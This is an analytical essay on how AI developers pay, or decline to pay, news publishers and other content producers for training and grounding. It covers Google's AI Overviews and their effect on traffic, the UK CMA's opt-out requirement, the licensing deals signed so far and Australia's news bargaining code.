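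Content used for grounding has the fewest substitutes. A developer can't get last night's events from an archive, synthetic text or a hired expert, so it has to find somebody who reported them. For most stories, though, one newspaper that will sell its coverage or leaves its site open is enough.

A paywall protects fresh reporting better than robots.txt does, because American law separately forbids breaking through technical barriers that control access to copyrighted work. The Times case may therefore matter to publishers even if training turns out to be legal. In their filings, the publishers question whether OpenAI got past paywalls, which OpenAI denies. A paywall also keeps out readers who arrive from a search engine and won't subscribe, so a publisher that depends on those readers would lose some income by using one to keep developers out.

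## Dependence on Google for readers

A publisher can block every other AI developer's bots and still be unable to refuse Google, because Google's search engine brings it readers. Platform dependence is a producer's reliance on one company for its audience or income, which it risks losing if it refuses that company. In the price formula, dependence raises the publisher's loss from refusing, *r*, and so lowers the least it will accept, *l* − *r*. Having close substitutes is a separate weakness, which lowers the most a developer will pay, *v* − *a*.

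Suppose a medical reference site's pages add $5 million a year to a search company's earnings from AI answers, beyond what the company could earn with substitutes. The answers cost the site $2 million in lost visits. If the site refused to supply its pages and the company dropped it from the search results, the site would lose $8 million. The lowest price it will accept is therefore $2 million − $8 million = −$6 million, meaning it would pay up to $6 million to stay in the results. An equal split of the gains from a deal sets the price at −$0.5 million, so the site pays the search company $0.5 million.

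A local newspaper also loses $2 million to the answers, but its subscribers come straight to its app, so refusing costs it nothing. Its pages are worth only $0.5 million to the company because other papers cover the same events. The newspaper wants at least $2 million, more than the company will pay, so they make no deal. The medical site's pages are worth ten times as much to the company, yet the site would provide them for free.

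Relying on a company for readers leads to such terms only if the company also makes those readers conditional on its use of the pages, as Google did in search. Google has long offered a control called Google-Extended, which keeps pages out of AI training and out of products such as its Gemini assistant. But one crawler collects pages for both search results and AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google usually places above those results. Publishers couldn't keep their pages out of the summaries without leaving the search engine, as Wolters Kluwer's *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won't Help* describes.

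### How many visits AI answers take

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) measured the loss by changing what people saw on Google. They paid 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer to install a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. It changed nothing for 396 people, removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up for 374, and sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. More than 95 percent of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

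On searches that triggered an Overview, people who saw it made 0.37 organic clicks per search (clicks to outside websites, excluding advertisements), compared with 0.62 for people without Overviews. Agarwal and Sen calculate a fall of 39.8 percent from the unrounded figures. The share of searches that ended without an organic click was 73 percent with Overviews and 54 percent without them, a relative increase of 34.5 percent. Clicks on advertisements stayed at about 0.02 per search, and people searched as often as before. At the end of the study, both groups rated their satisfaction with Google at about 4 out of 5.

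Two checks make the result convincing. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no Overview, and the effect appeared only where the Overview sat at the top of the page. Google chose the Overview's position, though, so differences between the questions may partly explain why the effect appeared only at the top.

The 39.8 percent applies only to searches with an Overview, about 41 percent of the total. When all searches are counted, the April draft of the paper gives 0.52 clicks per search with Overviews and 0.64 without, a fall of about 19 percent. According to PPC Land's report on the June revision, the effect was large for people seeking information but too small to detect for people looking for a particular site or wanting to buy something. A newspaper whose regular readers type its name into Google is therefore far less exposed than a site that people find only by asking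 questions.

The flat advertising clicks and unchanged satisfaction suggest that publishers lose visits without users gaining much, which supports the case for regulation. But they also give Google a reason to pay publishers little, since Overviews earned it nothing extra on these measures. Google's main gain may be that fewer people move to ChatGPT, which a two-week experiment couldn't detect.

The experiment excluded phones, and people who take paid surveys may search differently from everyone else. It measured clicks, not income. Advertising clicks are so rare that it could have missed a small change, and a five-point satisfaction scale may be too coarse to show a few seconds saved. The AI Mode group made even fewer outside clicks, 0.36 per search compared with 0.53 in the unchanged group, but so many of its members dropped out or evaded the extension that Agarwal and Sen treat this comparison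 as exploratory.

Google's public replies concern earlier studies. It said that the Pew study of AI summaries used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", and its search executive Liz Reid has argued that AI Overviews bring "higher-quality clicks". The first objection applies less to this experiment, which randomly assigned who saw the summaries, whereas Pew compared different searches. On click quality, Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful difference in how often people went back to the results, how often they left a site within ten seconds, or how long they stayed. They didn't measure subscriptions, so Google could still be right about a small number of valuable visitors.

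*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared search visits to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German, and separately in French, before and after Google made Overviews standard for American users in May 2024. About 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. Most readers of the German and French editions are in Europe, and Google did not start making Overviews standard in the European Union until 2025.

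The average English Wikipedia article received 4,222 search visits a month before the change and 3,559 afterwards, or 84.3 percent as many. Its German counterpart went from 624 to 557, or 89.2 percent as many. The ratio of these percentages is 0.945, so English visits fell by about 5.5 percent relative to German ones. They fell by 4.8 percent relative to French ones. These estimates imply about 100 million fewer search visits to English Wikipedia each month.

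The two studies' results are closer than they appear from the figures of 5 and 39.8 percent. If the experiment's 19 percent drop applied to the 40 percent of English Wikipedia's readers who are American, total visits would fall by 7.6 percent. Google also showed Overviews less widely in 2024 than in 2026. The Wikipedia estimate is the weaker evidence for cause and effect because it assumes that traffic to the language editions would otherwise have moved together. In Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's own test, the German result holds up only if any later drift between the editions stayed within 40 percent of the largest drift before May 2024. But the Wikipedia estimate covers eight months of real traffic to a site that AI summaries cite more than almost any other, and the citations did not make up for the lost visits.

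### The British requirement

The CMA's Publisher Conduct Requirement of 3 June 2026 is meant to separate search traffic from the use of pages in AI. The CMA had designated Google in October 2025 as having "strategic market status" in search, which lets it impose rules on a company without finding that the company broke the law.

Google must give publishers controls over grounding and training, and it may not push a publisher down its ordinary search results, or display its pages differently there, because the publisher used those controls. Another clause addresses the fear that Google would retaliate in other countries. The rule protects publishers anywhere in the world, but only in answers that Google shows to people in Britain. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google said it would offer the controls globally. A separate CMA requirement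 obliges Google to rank ordinary results objectively, according to *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search* (Saran, 2026).

Google was given six months, until 3 December 2026, to comply with most of the requirement. It was given nine months, until 3 March 2027, to let publishers withhold individual pages from AI answers in search, because Google said this needed more engineering. MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI* reports that Google began testing a control in June and then extended it to selected website owners.

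The protection still allows Google to obtain articles from open-source datasets after a publisher has withheld them, a gap that matters mainly for training. The CMA accepts this because anyone can use such datasets. Publishers objected that the datasets often contain articles copied without their owners' consent.

Many publishers wanted the CMA to go further and make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block the AI crawler at their own servers. The CMA decided that separate crawlers and better controls would work about equally well, but the controls would cost much less. A second full crawl of the web would impose a small cost on each site, and those costs add up across billions of sites. Google already runs other crawlers, but the CMA considered them a poor guide to the expense. Googlebot, its main crawler, made about half of all automated visits to websites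 in May 2025, while Google's image crawler made 3.3 percent.

The CMA also pointed out that Google could pass pages from its search crawler to its AI systems internally, so somebody would have to check Google's conduct even if it used separate crawlers. That is true, but the most important objection for bargaining is that, with one crawler, a service such as Cloudflare's can't charge Google for AI use without endangering the publisher's place in search. The publisher has to refuse AI use through a switch that Google designs and operates.

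Some publishers and consumer groups also asked the CMA to speed up its work on fair payment terms. The CMA preferred to see first whether the right to refuse would lead Google to pay. It will track how many publishers use the controls and what deals they make with Google before deciding whether to go further. Prices are hard to set well when the parties can't agree on what the content contributes, but waiting leaves publishers without a guaranteed payment while their traffic falls.

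### Why publishers may leave the switch alone

Suppose a publisher would earn $10 million a year from readers who come from Google if AI Overviews didn't exist. The Overviews reduce this by $2 million, roughly in proportion to the fall in the experiment across all searches. Of the remaining $8 million, $0.6 million comes from readers who click citations inside the Overviews, in line with Agarwal and Sen's finding that citations produced about 8 percent of clicks.

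| How the publisher refuses | Income from Google's readers if it refuses | Least it accepts to stay in AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves Google Search altogether | $0 | −$8.0m |
| It uses the new control while rivals stay in | $7.4m | −$0.6m |
| All publishers use the control and Overviews disappear | $10.0m | $2.0m |

The control reduces the publisher's loss from refusing from $8 million to $0.6 million. If the publisher's pages are worth $3 million a year to Google after allowing for substitutes, the equal-split price rises from −$2.5 million to $1.2 million. A publisher whose articles Google can easily replace gains almost nothing, because the control doesn't affect Google's access to substitutes, and Google can still get the publisher's pages for free.

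The second row shows the usual situation for a publisher deciding alone. Opting out doesn't bring back the lost visits, as in the earlier case where refusal stopped only the citations, and here the sites that stay in get the citations instead. According to a Wolters Kluwer commentary, which summarises a paper by its author and Spencer Cohen, opting out is therefore likely to leave a publisher worse off than its competitors. If another site has republished the publisher's articles, they may still appear in the Overview under that site's name.

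Exclusive work is the exception because Google can't replace it. Control over individual pages will help publishers withhold their investigations and keep their routine coverage available for citation.

Publishers also lack the information they need to decide whether to opt out of Google's AI features. Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* reports that Google showed publishers how often their pages appeared in these features but not how many clicks followed. Phil Andraos of Reuters said that Reuters could decide "very quickly" with enough data, but that it would probably run tests instead. The CMA requires Google to report how users engage with pages in AI answers, which should help if the figures include clicks.

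Publishers are included by default, so nervous or inattentive ones stay in. Some also doubt that opting out would leave their ordinary search rankings unharmed. Agarwal and Sen suggest that appearing in Overviews might, over time, improve a site's place in search, in which case withdrawing could hurt publishers even without a deliberate penalty. Stuart Forrest, formerly of the magazine publisher Bauer, told Digiday that Google could present low use of the control as proof that publishers were content. But the table suggests that use would be low even if every publisher would be better off with no Overviews at all.

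### Cases in Brussels and Washington

The European Commission opened a formal investigation in December 2025 into whether Google broke competition law by using publishers' and YouTube content for AI without proper payment or a workable way to refuse. Its officials have since sent publishers a questionnaire, with answers due on 28 August 2026, asking whether Google's new opt-out control is enough, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*.

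Google launched AI Overviews in France on 22 July 2026. Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026) reported that French daily newspapers complained to the national competition authority the following month. Five French publishers' associations then added evidence from the launch to the Commission's case. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the case was still open at the end of October and that Google could be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual revenue.

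Wolters Kluwer's commentary argues that the Commission should look beyond consent. On this view, the harm comes from Google placing its own answer above the sites that compete with it for readers, and an opt-out leaves that answer in place. The remedy would be to restrict Overviews themselves, at least temporarily. Agarwal and Sen's results give this argument some support, since the loss of clicks was concentrated where the Overview came first. But a restriction would also take the summaries away from people who like them, and Agarwal and Sen did not examine whether Google broke competition law.

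American publishers have had less success with competition law. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google in September 2025, alleging that the company forced publishers to supply content for AI while taking away their traffic. Chegg, an education company, brought a similar suit. Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both on 30 September 2026, writing that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*).

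Mehta had ruled in 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Montti (2026), in *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims*, describes a gap between worries about monopoly power and what federal law covers. A publisher can depend on a monopolist and suffer for it without having a claim that an American court will hear. The British regime gives publishers more protection because the CMA can act directly on the imbalance in bargaining power. American publishers can still bring copyright suits, such as those against OpenAI.

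### OpenAI and Anthropic

Google complained to the CMA that the requirement could place it under heavier restrictions than its AI rivals. The treatment differs because publishers lose more by refusing Google than by refusing its rivals. OpenAI, for example, has no dominant search engine from which it could withhold traffic, and ChatGPT sends publishers few readers. OpenAI also uses separate crawlers for training and search, so a publisher can refuse training and still appear in ChatGPT's search results.

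Anthropic controls even less of a publisher's traffic. A publisher that blocks Anthropic's bots loses any readers Claude's citations would have brought but keeps its place in Google's search results.

When OpenAI or Anthropic offers a publisher a low price, the reason is therefore unlikely to be that the publisher depends on the company for readers. The low price is better explained by close substitutes for the publisher's work and the chance that courts will allow unpaid copying. That could change if people come to rely on assistants for what they now look up on Google, because an assistant that sends a publisher a third of its readers would be as hard to refuse as Google is today.

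Google's hold on publishers may weaken as it answers more questions on its own pages, because publishers that get fewer visits from Google have less to lose by leaving its search results. People Inc., a large American magazine publisher, lost 800 million visits from Google between early 2024 and early 2026, according to Digiday. One publishing executive told Digiday that removing a site from Google's results, once suicidal, was now something "pretty much everyone's got a model for".

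## What the signed deals pay, and to whom

Signed contracts should show whether producers really accept poor terms, but most prices are secret. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) gives amounts for only 16 of the 73 announced data deals it collected. Those 16 add up to $677.3 million, and News Corp's reported $250 million contract with OpenAI would make up more than a third of that.

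Rob Kelly, who once ran a magazine company's licensing business, keeps a longer list of 99 deals and discusses it in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (Price, 2026) takes several amounts from the Open Markets Institute's report on the market. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of deals and lawsuits in Press Gazette, a British trade publication. In the table, "disclosed" figures come from the company itself, and "reported" figures come from journalists or researchers.

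| Seller and buyer | Payment | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | $250m over five years | Reported | The Media Copilot |
| News Corp and Meta | Up to $50m a year for three years | Reported | Davies |
| Reddit and Google | $60m a year | Reported | Jia and colleagues |
| The New York Times and Amazon | About $20m a year | Reported | Price |
| People Inc. and OpenAI | At least $16m a year | Reported | Price |
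| Thomson Reuters, AI licences in total | $33m | Disclosed | Price |
| People Inc. and Meta | Flat fee | Amount not public | Davies |
| Reach and Amazon | Depends on use | Amount not public | Tobitt |

The amounts reported for individual contracts don't come from the companies that signed them. Some are probably close, such as the price of News Corp's deal with Meta, which the Wall Street Journal, a News Corp paper, reported. But a price given as "up to" some amount can depend on conditions, and a headline figure can include things other than money. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, says in AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026) that part of News Corp's $250 million is credits for OpenAI's technology.

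### What $50 million a year amounts to

News Corp's contract with OpenAI averages $50 million a year. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November.

| Compared with | Size | $50m as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue in 2024, when it signed | More than $3.5bn | At most 1.4% |
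| OpenAI's annualised revenue, November 2026 | About $50bn | 0.1% |
| News Corp's revenue, year to June 2026 | $9.03bn | 0.55% |
| News Corp's operating earnings, same year | $1.63bn | 3.1% |

The earnings in the last row are before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Comparing the licence money with earnings is useful because a licence costs a publisher almost nothing to fulfil once the journalists have written the articles. Kelly calls the money "gravy" and thinks it could exceed the profit of most of News Corp's individual publications.

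News Corp's fee fell from about 1.4 percent of OpenAI's revenue to 0.1 percent because OpenAI grew while the fee stayed the same. That small share doesn't show that News Corp made a bad deal. People pay OpenAI to write code, draft letters and do many other things for which the Journal's reporting is irrelevant, so the share can't measure what News Corp contributes. Revenue also doesn't show what OpenAI could afford to pay, since much of it goes on running the models.

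News Corp's share is also hard to interpret, because its revenue includes property websites and book publishing. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) limits the licence to news and information publications. The company's News Media unit, which excludes the Journal, took in $574 million in the June 2026 quarter, according to AdNews' *News Corp posts record results as its pursues 'pilferers'* (2026). At that pace the unit would take in $2.3 billion a year. The $50 million is about 2 percent of that, and a smaller share of the revenue of all the publications the licence covers.

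### Do the large deals fail the three tests?

By the loss test, News Corp comes out ahead if ChatGPT costs the licensed publications less than $50 million a year. It very likely came out ahead when the contract began. OpenAI's expert in the New York case found no effect on publishers' traffic, and even if the expert underestimated the effect, losing 2 percent of revenue to a single assistant would have been a lot in 2024. But the contract runs until 2029, and the fee apparently won't rise if more readers start asking ChatGPT for the news. Readers lost to Google's summaries don't count in this test, because News Corp would lose them with or without the contract.

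By this test, the Times got a better deal from Amazon than the $20 million suggests. Digiday asked eight publishers to rate the AI companies at the end of 2025, and observed that Amazon didn't appear to be using licensed content for AI search. The Times could therefore take Amazon's money without supplying a product that competes directly for its readers.

The competitive price is harder to find. OpenAI and Meta have each agreed to pay News Corp about the same amount, but that doesn't establish a going rate. News Corp can sell to both, so they never had to outbid each other, and Meta may have started from the price OpenAI had paid.

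Purcell points to a much lower market price. Bright Data, which sells data copied from the web, lists news articles at $250 per 100,000, or a quarter of a cent each. At that rate, the 10,000 articles that Man of Many published over 13 years are worth $25, although they cost millions to produce. Purcell regards that price as the floor from which every negotiation starts.

At a quarter of a cent per article, $50 million would buy 20 billion, far more than News Corp could ever have published. OpenAI must therefore be paying mostly for something a scraped archive doesn't provide, such as new articles, reliable access or protection from a lawsuit.

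Fresh pages cost more to scrape than old ones. TollBit (2026) puts the price of advanced scraping at up to $22.50 per 1,000 pages. At that price, a developer could scrape 2.2 billion pages for $50 million a year. TollBit charges bots for access, so it has an interest in making scraping look expensive, but even at a lower price, a developer would face a substantial bill for news it refuses to license. This helps explain why large publishers can get significant sums for grounding.

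By the marginal contribution test, almost any payment for training is generous. The legal scholar Matthew Sag says that one work contributes approximately nothing to a training set of trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and that the Times would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3. But nobody has published how much one publisher's articles add to an assistant's earnings through grounding, so the test can't show whether the large deals are good or bad.

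A payment below the producer's own loss would point to the AI developer's control over users. None of the large deals shows one, though it would be hard to detect because publishers don't disclose their losses. But OpenAI pays News Corp $50 million and sends it few readers, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which the seller pays for access to an audience.

### From archives to live news

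The Associated Press has licensed different material to each of three AI developers. It licensed its archive to OpenAI in 2023, and in January 2025 Google announced that the agency would supply a real-time feed for Gemini. Just before the November 2026 US midterm elections, Anthropic licensed the agency's polling data, and Claude credited the agency when users asked for the latest numbers on election night. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, relays a report that this was Anthropic's first payment to a digital news publisher. Neither side disclosed the price.

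Kelly sees the same shift across the 99 deals. In 2024 the vast majority of announced deals included training. By September 2026 training was the emphasis in about 40 to 50 percent, while grounding was catching up. The decline in training may be smaller than it looks, because a contract can include training without emphasising it.

Data on bots are mixed. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* cites TollBit data showing that training crawls fell by about 15 percent between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while visits by retrieval bots rose by about 33 percent. But Purcell cites Cloudflare data showing that training rose from 22 to 52 percent of crawler requests in a year. If the Cloudflare data are right, developers still want text for training but see less need to pay for it. That would be a sensible response to the 2025 rulings on books, in which two judges found training lawful.

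British publishers seem to be finding buyers for both uses. Copyright Agency's *New UK report shows how publishers are licensing for AI* (2026) summarises a study of British publishing that predicted the number of publishers licensing to AI developers would almost double during 2026. According to Library Learning Space, the study also predicted that every major British academic publisher would be licensing by the end of the year.

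The way developers pay is changing more slowly. Amazon pays Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express in Britain, according to how much it uses Reach's content in its Nova model and Alexa assistant. By contrast, People Inc.'s chief innovation officer, Jon Roberts, called its agreement with Meta a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal", according to Davies. People Inc. told investors that Meta and Apple News contributed significantly to the $52.7 million it earned from "licensing and other" in the third quarter of 2026.

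Suppose a newspaper can choose between a flat $1 million a year and one cent each time an assistant uses an article. The two pay the same at 100 million uses a year. With the flat fee, additional uses cost the developer nothing, so the assistant can use the newspaper's work without limit, even to answer questions that would otherwise have sent the newspaper a reader. With payment by use, the newspaper earns more as the assistant grows, but the developer saves money whenever it gets the same story from a cheaper source. Payment by use therefore suits a producer with exclusive work much better than one whose coverage overlaps with other outlets' coverage.

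Revenue sharing also puts the risk on the producer. Publishers that joined Perplexity's revenue-sharing programme told Digiday that they received a fraction of what OpenAI had been offering others. ProRata, a start-up, promises publishers half of its advertising revenue, but Kelly said in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, it hadn't paid them yet.

Some companies want customers instead of fees. Yelp's deal with OpenAI puts a button in ChatGPT's answers that lets a person looking for a plumber ask for a quote. Kelly expects the Times to eventually settle with OpenAI on similar terms and sell subscriptions, games and recipes inside the answers. If such contracts become common, the bottleneck theory will apply more strongly, because a company that depends on ChatGPT's users for income will accept less money to stay in its answers.

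News publishers have so far received little of that benefit. TollBit found that people clicked through from AI tools to publishers with licensing deals 8.8 percent of the time in early 2025 and 1.3 percent by the end of the year. The rate for publishers without deals fell from 0.8 percent in the second quarter to 0.27 percent. Brookings, in a commentary by a co-author of the Open Markets Institute's report, concludes that the "deal premium" had "essentially evaporated". The gap shrank from about eight percentage points to one, but publishers with deals still got about five times the click rate of the others. They are also mostly well-known brands, which people may click more often with or without a contract.

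The lost clicks should make publishers ask for more. Clicks fell by 85 percent for publishers with deals. In the example of the assistant with 50 million users, the same fall would cut the value of citations from $1 million to $150,000 and raise the least the publisher will accept from $1.5 million to $2.35 million. This holds only if refusing a deal stops the developer from using the articles.

### Publishers without an offer

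OpenAI has agreements with about 35 publishers, according to Price, and Microsoft's marketplace opened with eight. The Open Markets Institute describes a three-tier market in which such deals and marketplaces sit above an unpaid majority, which includes most local newspapers, regional broadcasters, ethnic and indigenous media, and specialist outlets. Most publishers in languages other than English are also in this group, though Meta has signed *Le Monde* in France and OpenAI has signed the Brazilian newspaper *Folha*.

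Announced deals may understate how many publishers are paid. Amazon says that more than 200 outlets supply Alexa+, its AI assistant, but only a few of those deals are public. Probably few of them pay much. Scaling down the public prices, Purcell estimates that a medium-sized independent publisher could expect "low hundreds of thousands a year at best", and adds that the AI companies aren't calling such publishers.

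Several publishers told Digiday that OpenAI and Microsoft hadn't responded when they got in touch. Kelly thinks medium-sized publishers are in the worst position, because large publishers have lawyers and small ones mostly want to be discovered.

Nobody has offered these publishers any terms, so the prediction that producers accept poor ones doesn't quite describe them. A developer that can use their articles without a licence has little reason to pay for one. TollBit's data suggest that refusing access achieves little, since 30 percent of AI bots' page fetches in the last quarter of 2025 went against a site's robots.txt file.

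Individual writers and artists do even worse. Of the 73 deals that Jia and colleagues collected, six mention sharing revenue with the people who made the work, and only one of those amounts, $2,500, is public. Reddit had earned $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Few of those volunteers lost any income, so the arrangement passes the loss test, but it gives them no share of the value their posts contributed.

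### Music and news

If overlap holds prices down, music companies should get better terms than news publishers. In the earlier examples, ten newspapers with overlapping coverage received 2.5 percent of the value they created for the developer, while three record companies with irreplaceable catalogues received 90 percent.

There is too little public evidence on music prices to check this. News, images, academic work and users' posts account for 71 of the 73 deals in the survey by Jia and colleagues, so at most two are for music. Suno, a song generator that launched before it had any licences, only partly fits the theory, because it makes new songs and doesn't depend on any particular catalogue.

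Deals for written work are slightly easier to compare. Google pays Reddit, whose conversations exist nowhere else, a reported $60 million a year, three times what Amazon pays the Times. Reddit is also in a good position to withhold those conversations. *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) reports that it will test closing the site to people who haven't logged in, partly to keep AI companies from copying its posts. Search engines are sending it fewer visitors, according to *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (EconoTimes, 2026), so it has less to lose by requiring a login. If Google still pays the same, the licence made up only about 1.7 percent of Reddit's $895 million in revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

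Stock photographs don't fit so well, because many are interchangeable, yet Shutterstock signed several licences worth tens of millions of dollars each in 2023 and 2024. Sag's explanation covers this case. Negotiating a contract takes time and incurs legal fees, so licensing for training is worthwhile only with owners who hold clear rights to large collections, as Shutterstock, Reddit, News Corp and the record companies do. A developer that wanted the same amount of local news would have to negotiate with hundreds of owners, each with little to sell.

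Copyright law also protects more of a song's value than of a news report's. A song's value lies mainly in its melody, words and sound, which copyright protects, while a news report's value lies largely in its facts, which anyone may repeat. A song generator that reproduces a melody therefore faces more legal risk than an assistant that retells a news story in its own words. This would give record companies more bargaining power than news publishers even if their catalogues were easy to replace. The theory of overlap probably explains part of music's advantage over news, but the ownership and legal explanations predict the same advantage, and no public price makes it possible to tell the three apart.

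### Are developers paying for legal peace?

Developers may be paying mainly to avoid lawsuits, in which case the price depends on the publisher's chance of winning in court and has little to do with its articles. The pattern of deals supports this view. Brookings says the publishers that get individual contracts are those most likely to be able to sue. OpenAI signed with News Corp about five months after the Times sued it, and Folha dropped its own case in return for a commercial agreement. Jia and colleagues link four of the deals they study to litigation and treat them as hedges against losing in court.

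News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, is open about pursuing both deals and lawsuits, an approach he calls "woo and sue". In August 2026 he told investors that the company was in advanced talks with several more AI companies, and warned customers of other AI companies that they might be holding stolen goods, as Katz (2026) also reported in *News Corp CEO Warns of ‘Slimy Sea of AI Slop’*.

Anthropic has paid content producers both with and without a lawsuit. It paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by book authors, but at first it paid news publishers nothing. As late as August 2026, media executives said that Anthropic regarded its use of their content as fair use and had no plans to license any. It then paid the Associated Press, even though no news publisher had sued it. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic wanted accurate polling data on election night, but a company preparing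 to go public also has reasons to avoid new disputes.

Amazon's and Meta's deals are harder to explain as responses to lawsuits. At the end of 2025, Digiday counted 13 publisher lawsuits against OpenAI and none against Amazon or Meta, yet both were signing publishers. A company can still pay to prevent a suit, and the Times had shown that it was willing to go to court. The Times can also afford to stay there, since its AI litigation cost about $4 million in the third quarter of 2026, less than the roughly $5 million that Amazon pays it each quarter.

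The price Meta agreed to pay News Corp is the best evidence that developers are buying more than protection from lawsuits over training. If that protection were all publishers had been selling, the price should have dropped sharply after the June 2025 rulings in favour of Anthropic and Meta. But nine months later, Meta agreed to pay up to $50 million a year, about as much as OpenAI had agreed to pay in 2024. Davies connects Meta's deals with the spread of its Muse assistant, whose users ask about local news, sport and politics in each new country.

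Meta may still be paying to avoid lawsuits over grounding, which those rulings didn't cover. A ruling from Judge Stein in the Times case that grounding is lawful would help separate the two explanations. If developers then offered much less for new contracts and renewals, legal risk would have been keeping prices up. If offers stayed about the same, developers would be paying for fresh news and reliable access to it.

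## Laws that make platforms pay for news

In a copyright suit, an AI developer risks having to pay for work it has already copied. A bargaining code, a law that requires or pressures platforms to negotiate payment with news publishers, creates a similar risk without anyone having to prove infringement. Australia passed the first such code in 2021, before chatbots were widely used, and targeted Google and Facebook.

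### How the Australian code works

Australia's competition regulator concluded in 2019 that publishers could not avoid dealing with Google and Facebook and so had little power to bargain with them. Voluntary talks made little progress on payment, so the government decided to impose a mandatory code. The Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code) Act* (2021) took effect on 3 March 2021.

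The code binds a company only after a minister designates it. The minister must consider whether the company has a significant bargaining advantage over Australian news businesses, and whether it has made a significant contribution to the industry through deals with them. The company gets at least 30 days' notice before it is designated.

Once a minister has designated a platform, any registered news business can demand to bargain with it. To register, a business generally needs annual revenue above A$150,000, and its main purpose must be public-interest news for Australians. Both sides must negotiate in good faith. If they haven't agreed after three months, they go to mediation, which lasts two months unless both want longer. After that, only the news business can call for arbitration over the price.

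Each side then proposes to a panel one lump sum for two years' use of the news. The panel must choose one of the two sums, unless it thinks both are highly likely to seriously harm Australian news or consumers. In that case, it may adjust the more reasonable one.

In choosing, the panel has to consider how the news benefits the platform, how the platform benefits the publisher, what each spends, and the imbalance of bargaining power between them. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2021), considering the imbalance allows the panel to ask what the two sides would have agreed without it. In the price formula, that means setting *r*, the publisher's loss from refusing, to zero. The medical reference site in the earlier example paid its search company $0.5 million because it needed the search traffic. Without the threat of losing that traffic, the price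 would lie between $2 million and $5 million, and an equal split would pay the site $3.5 million. The panel also cannot order a publisher to pay the platform.

### Why final offers move closer together

If an arbitrator splits the difference between two offers, both sides gain by exaggerating. A publisher that would be happy with A$10 million should ask for A$30 million, and the platform should offer nothing. Final-offer arbitration discourages this because the arbitrator must choose one of the two offers, so a party that makes an extreme offer risks having the other side's chosen.

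Suppose both sides think the panel is equally likely to value the news at any figure from A$8 million to A$12 million. The panel picks whichever offer is closer to its valuation.

| Publisher asks | Platform offers | Halfway point | Chance the panel picks the publisher's figure | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A$20m | A$5m | A$12.5m | 0% | A$5m |
| A$12m | A$5m | A$8.5m | 87.5% | A$11.1m |
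| A$12m | A$8m | A$10m | 50% | A$10m |

A demand for A$20 million always loses, so the publisher cuts it to A$12 million and nearly always wins. The platform then does better by raising its offer to A$8 million. Neither side can then gain by changing its figure alone. If the publisher dropped to A$11 million, it would win more often, but the average payment it receives would fall to about A$9.9 million.

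In this example the two offers end up A$4 million apart, equal to the range of the panel's possible valuations, so the rule works best when both sides can predict the panel's view. The first arbitration would have been somewhat risky because there were no earlier awards to go by. A party that dislikes risk will move its offer closer to the middle, and both sides have a reason to settle near A$10 million without arbitration.

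### Deals without a designation

No arbitration ever took place, because no minister designated a platform. Yet Google signed 23 agreements with news businesses and Meta, which owns Facebook, signed 13, according to the Australian Treasury's review of the first year, *News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2022). Press estimates put the total at A$200 million to A$250 million a year, of which Meta paid about A$70 million. The contracts are confidential, so the Treasury could not verify these sums, but it had received nothing to suggest they were wrong, according to its *News Bargaining Incentive* (2025).

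The threat of designation worked because each deal a platform signed made designation less likely. A minister had to take a platform's existing deals into account when deciding whether to designate it. Suppose a platform expected arbitrators to award publishers A$200 million a year if it was designated, and saw a 75 percent chance of designation if it signed nothing. It would then pay up to A$150 million a year for deals that removed the risk.

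Some publishers missed out because a platform needed only enough deals to keep the minister from applying the code to it, and it could choose which publishers to sign. Meta signed with the public broadcaster ABC but refused to negotiate with SBS, the other public broadcaster, or with The Conversation, a site where academics write about the news. Meta seems to have stopped negotiating in the second half of 2021, and told the Treasury that its budget was limited. Commercial Radio Australia said that 90 percent of commercial radio networks had failed to get a deal with Google and 95 percent with Meta.

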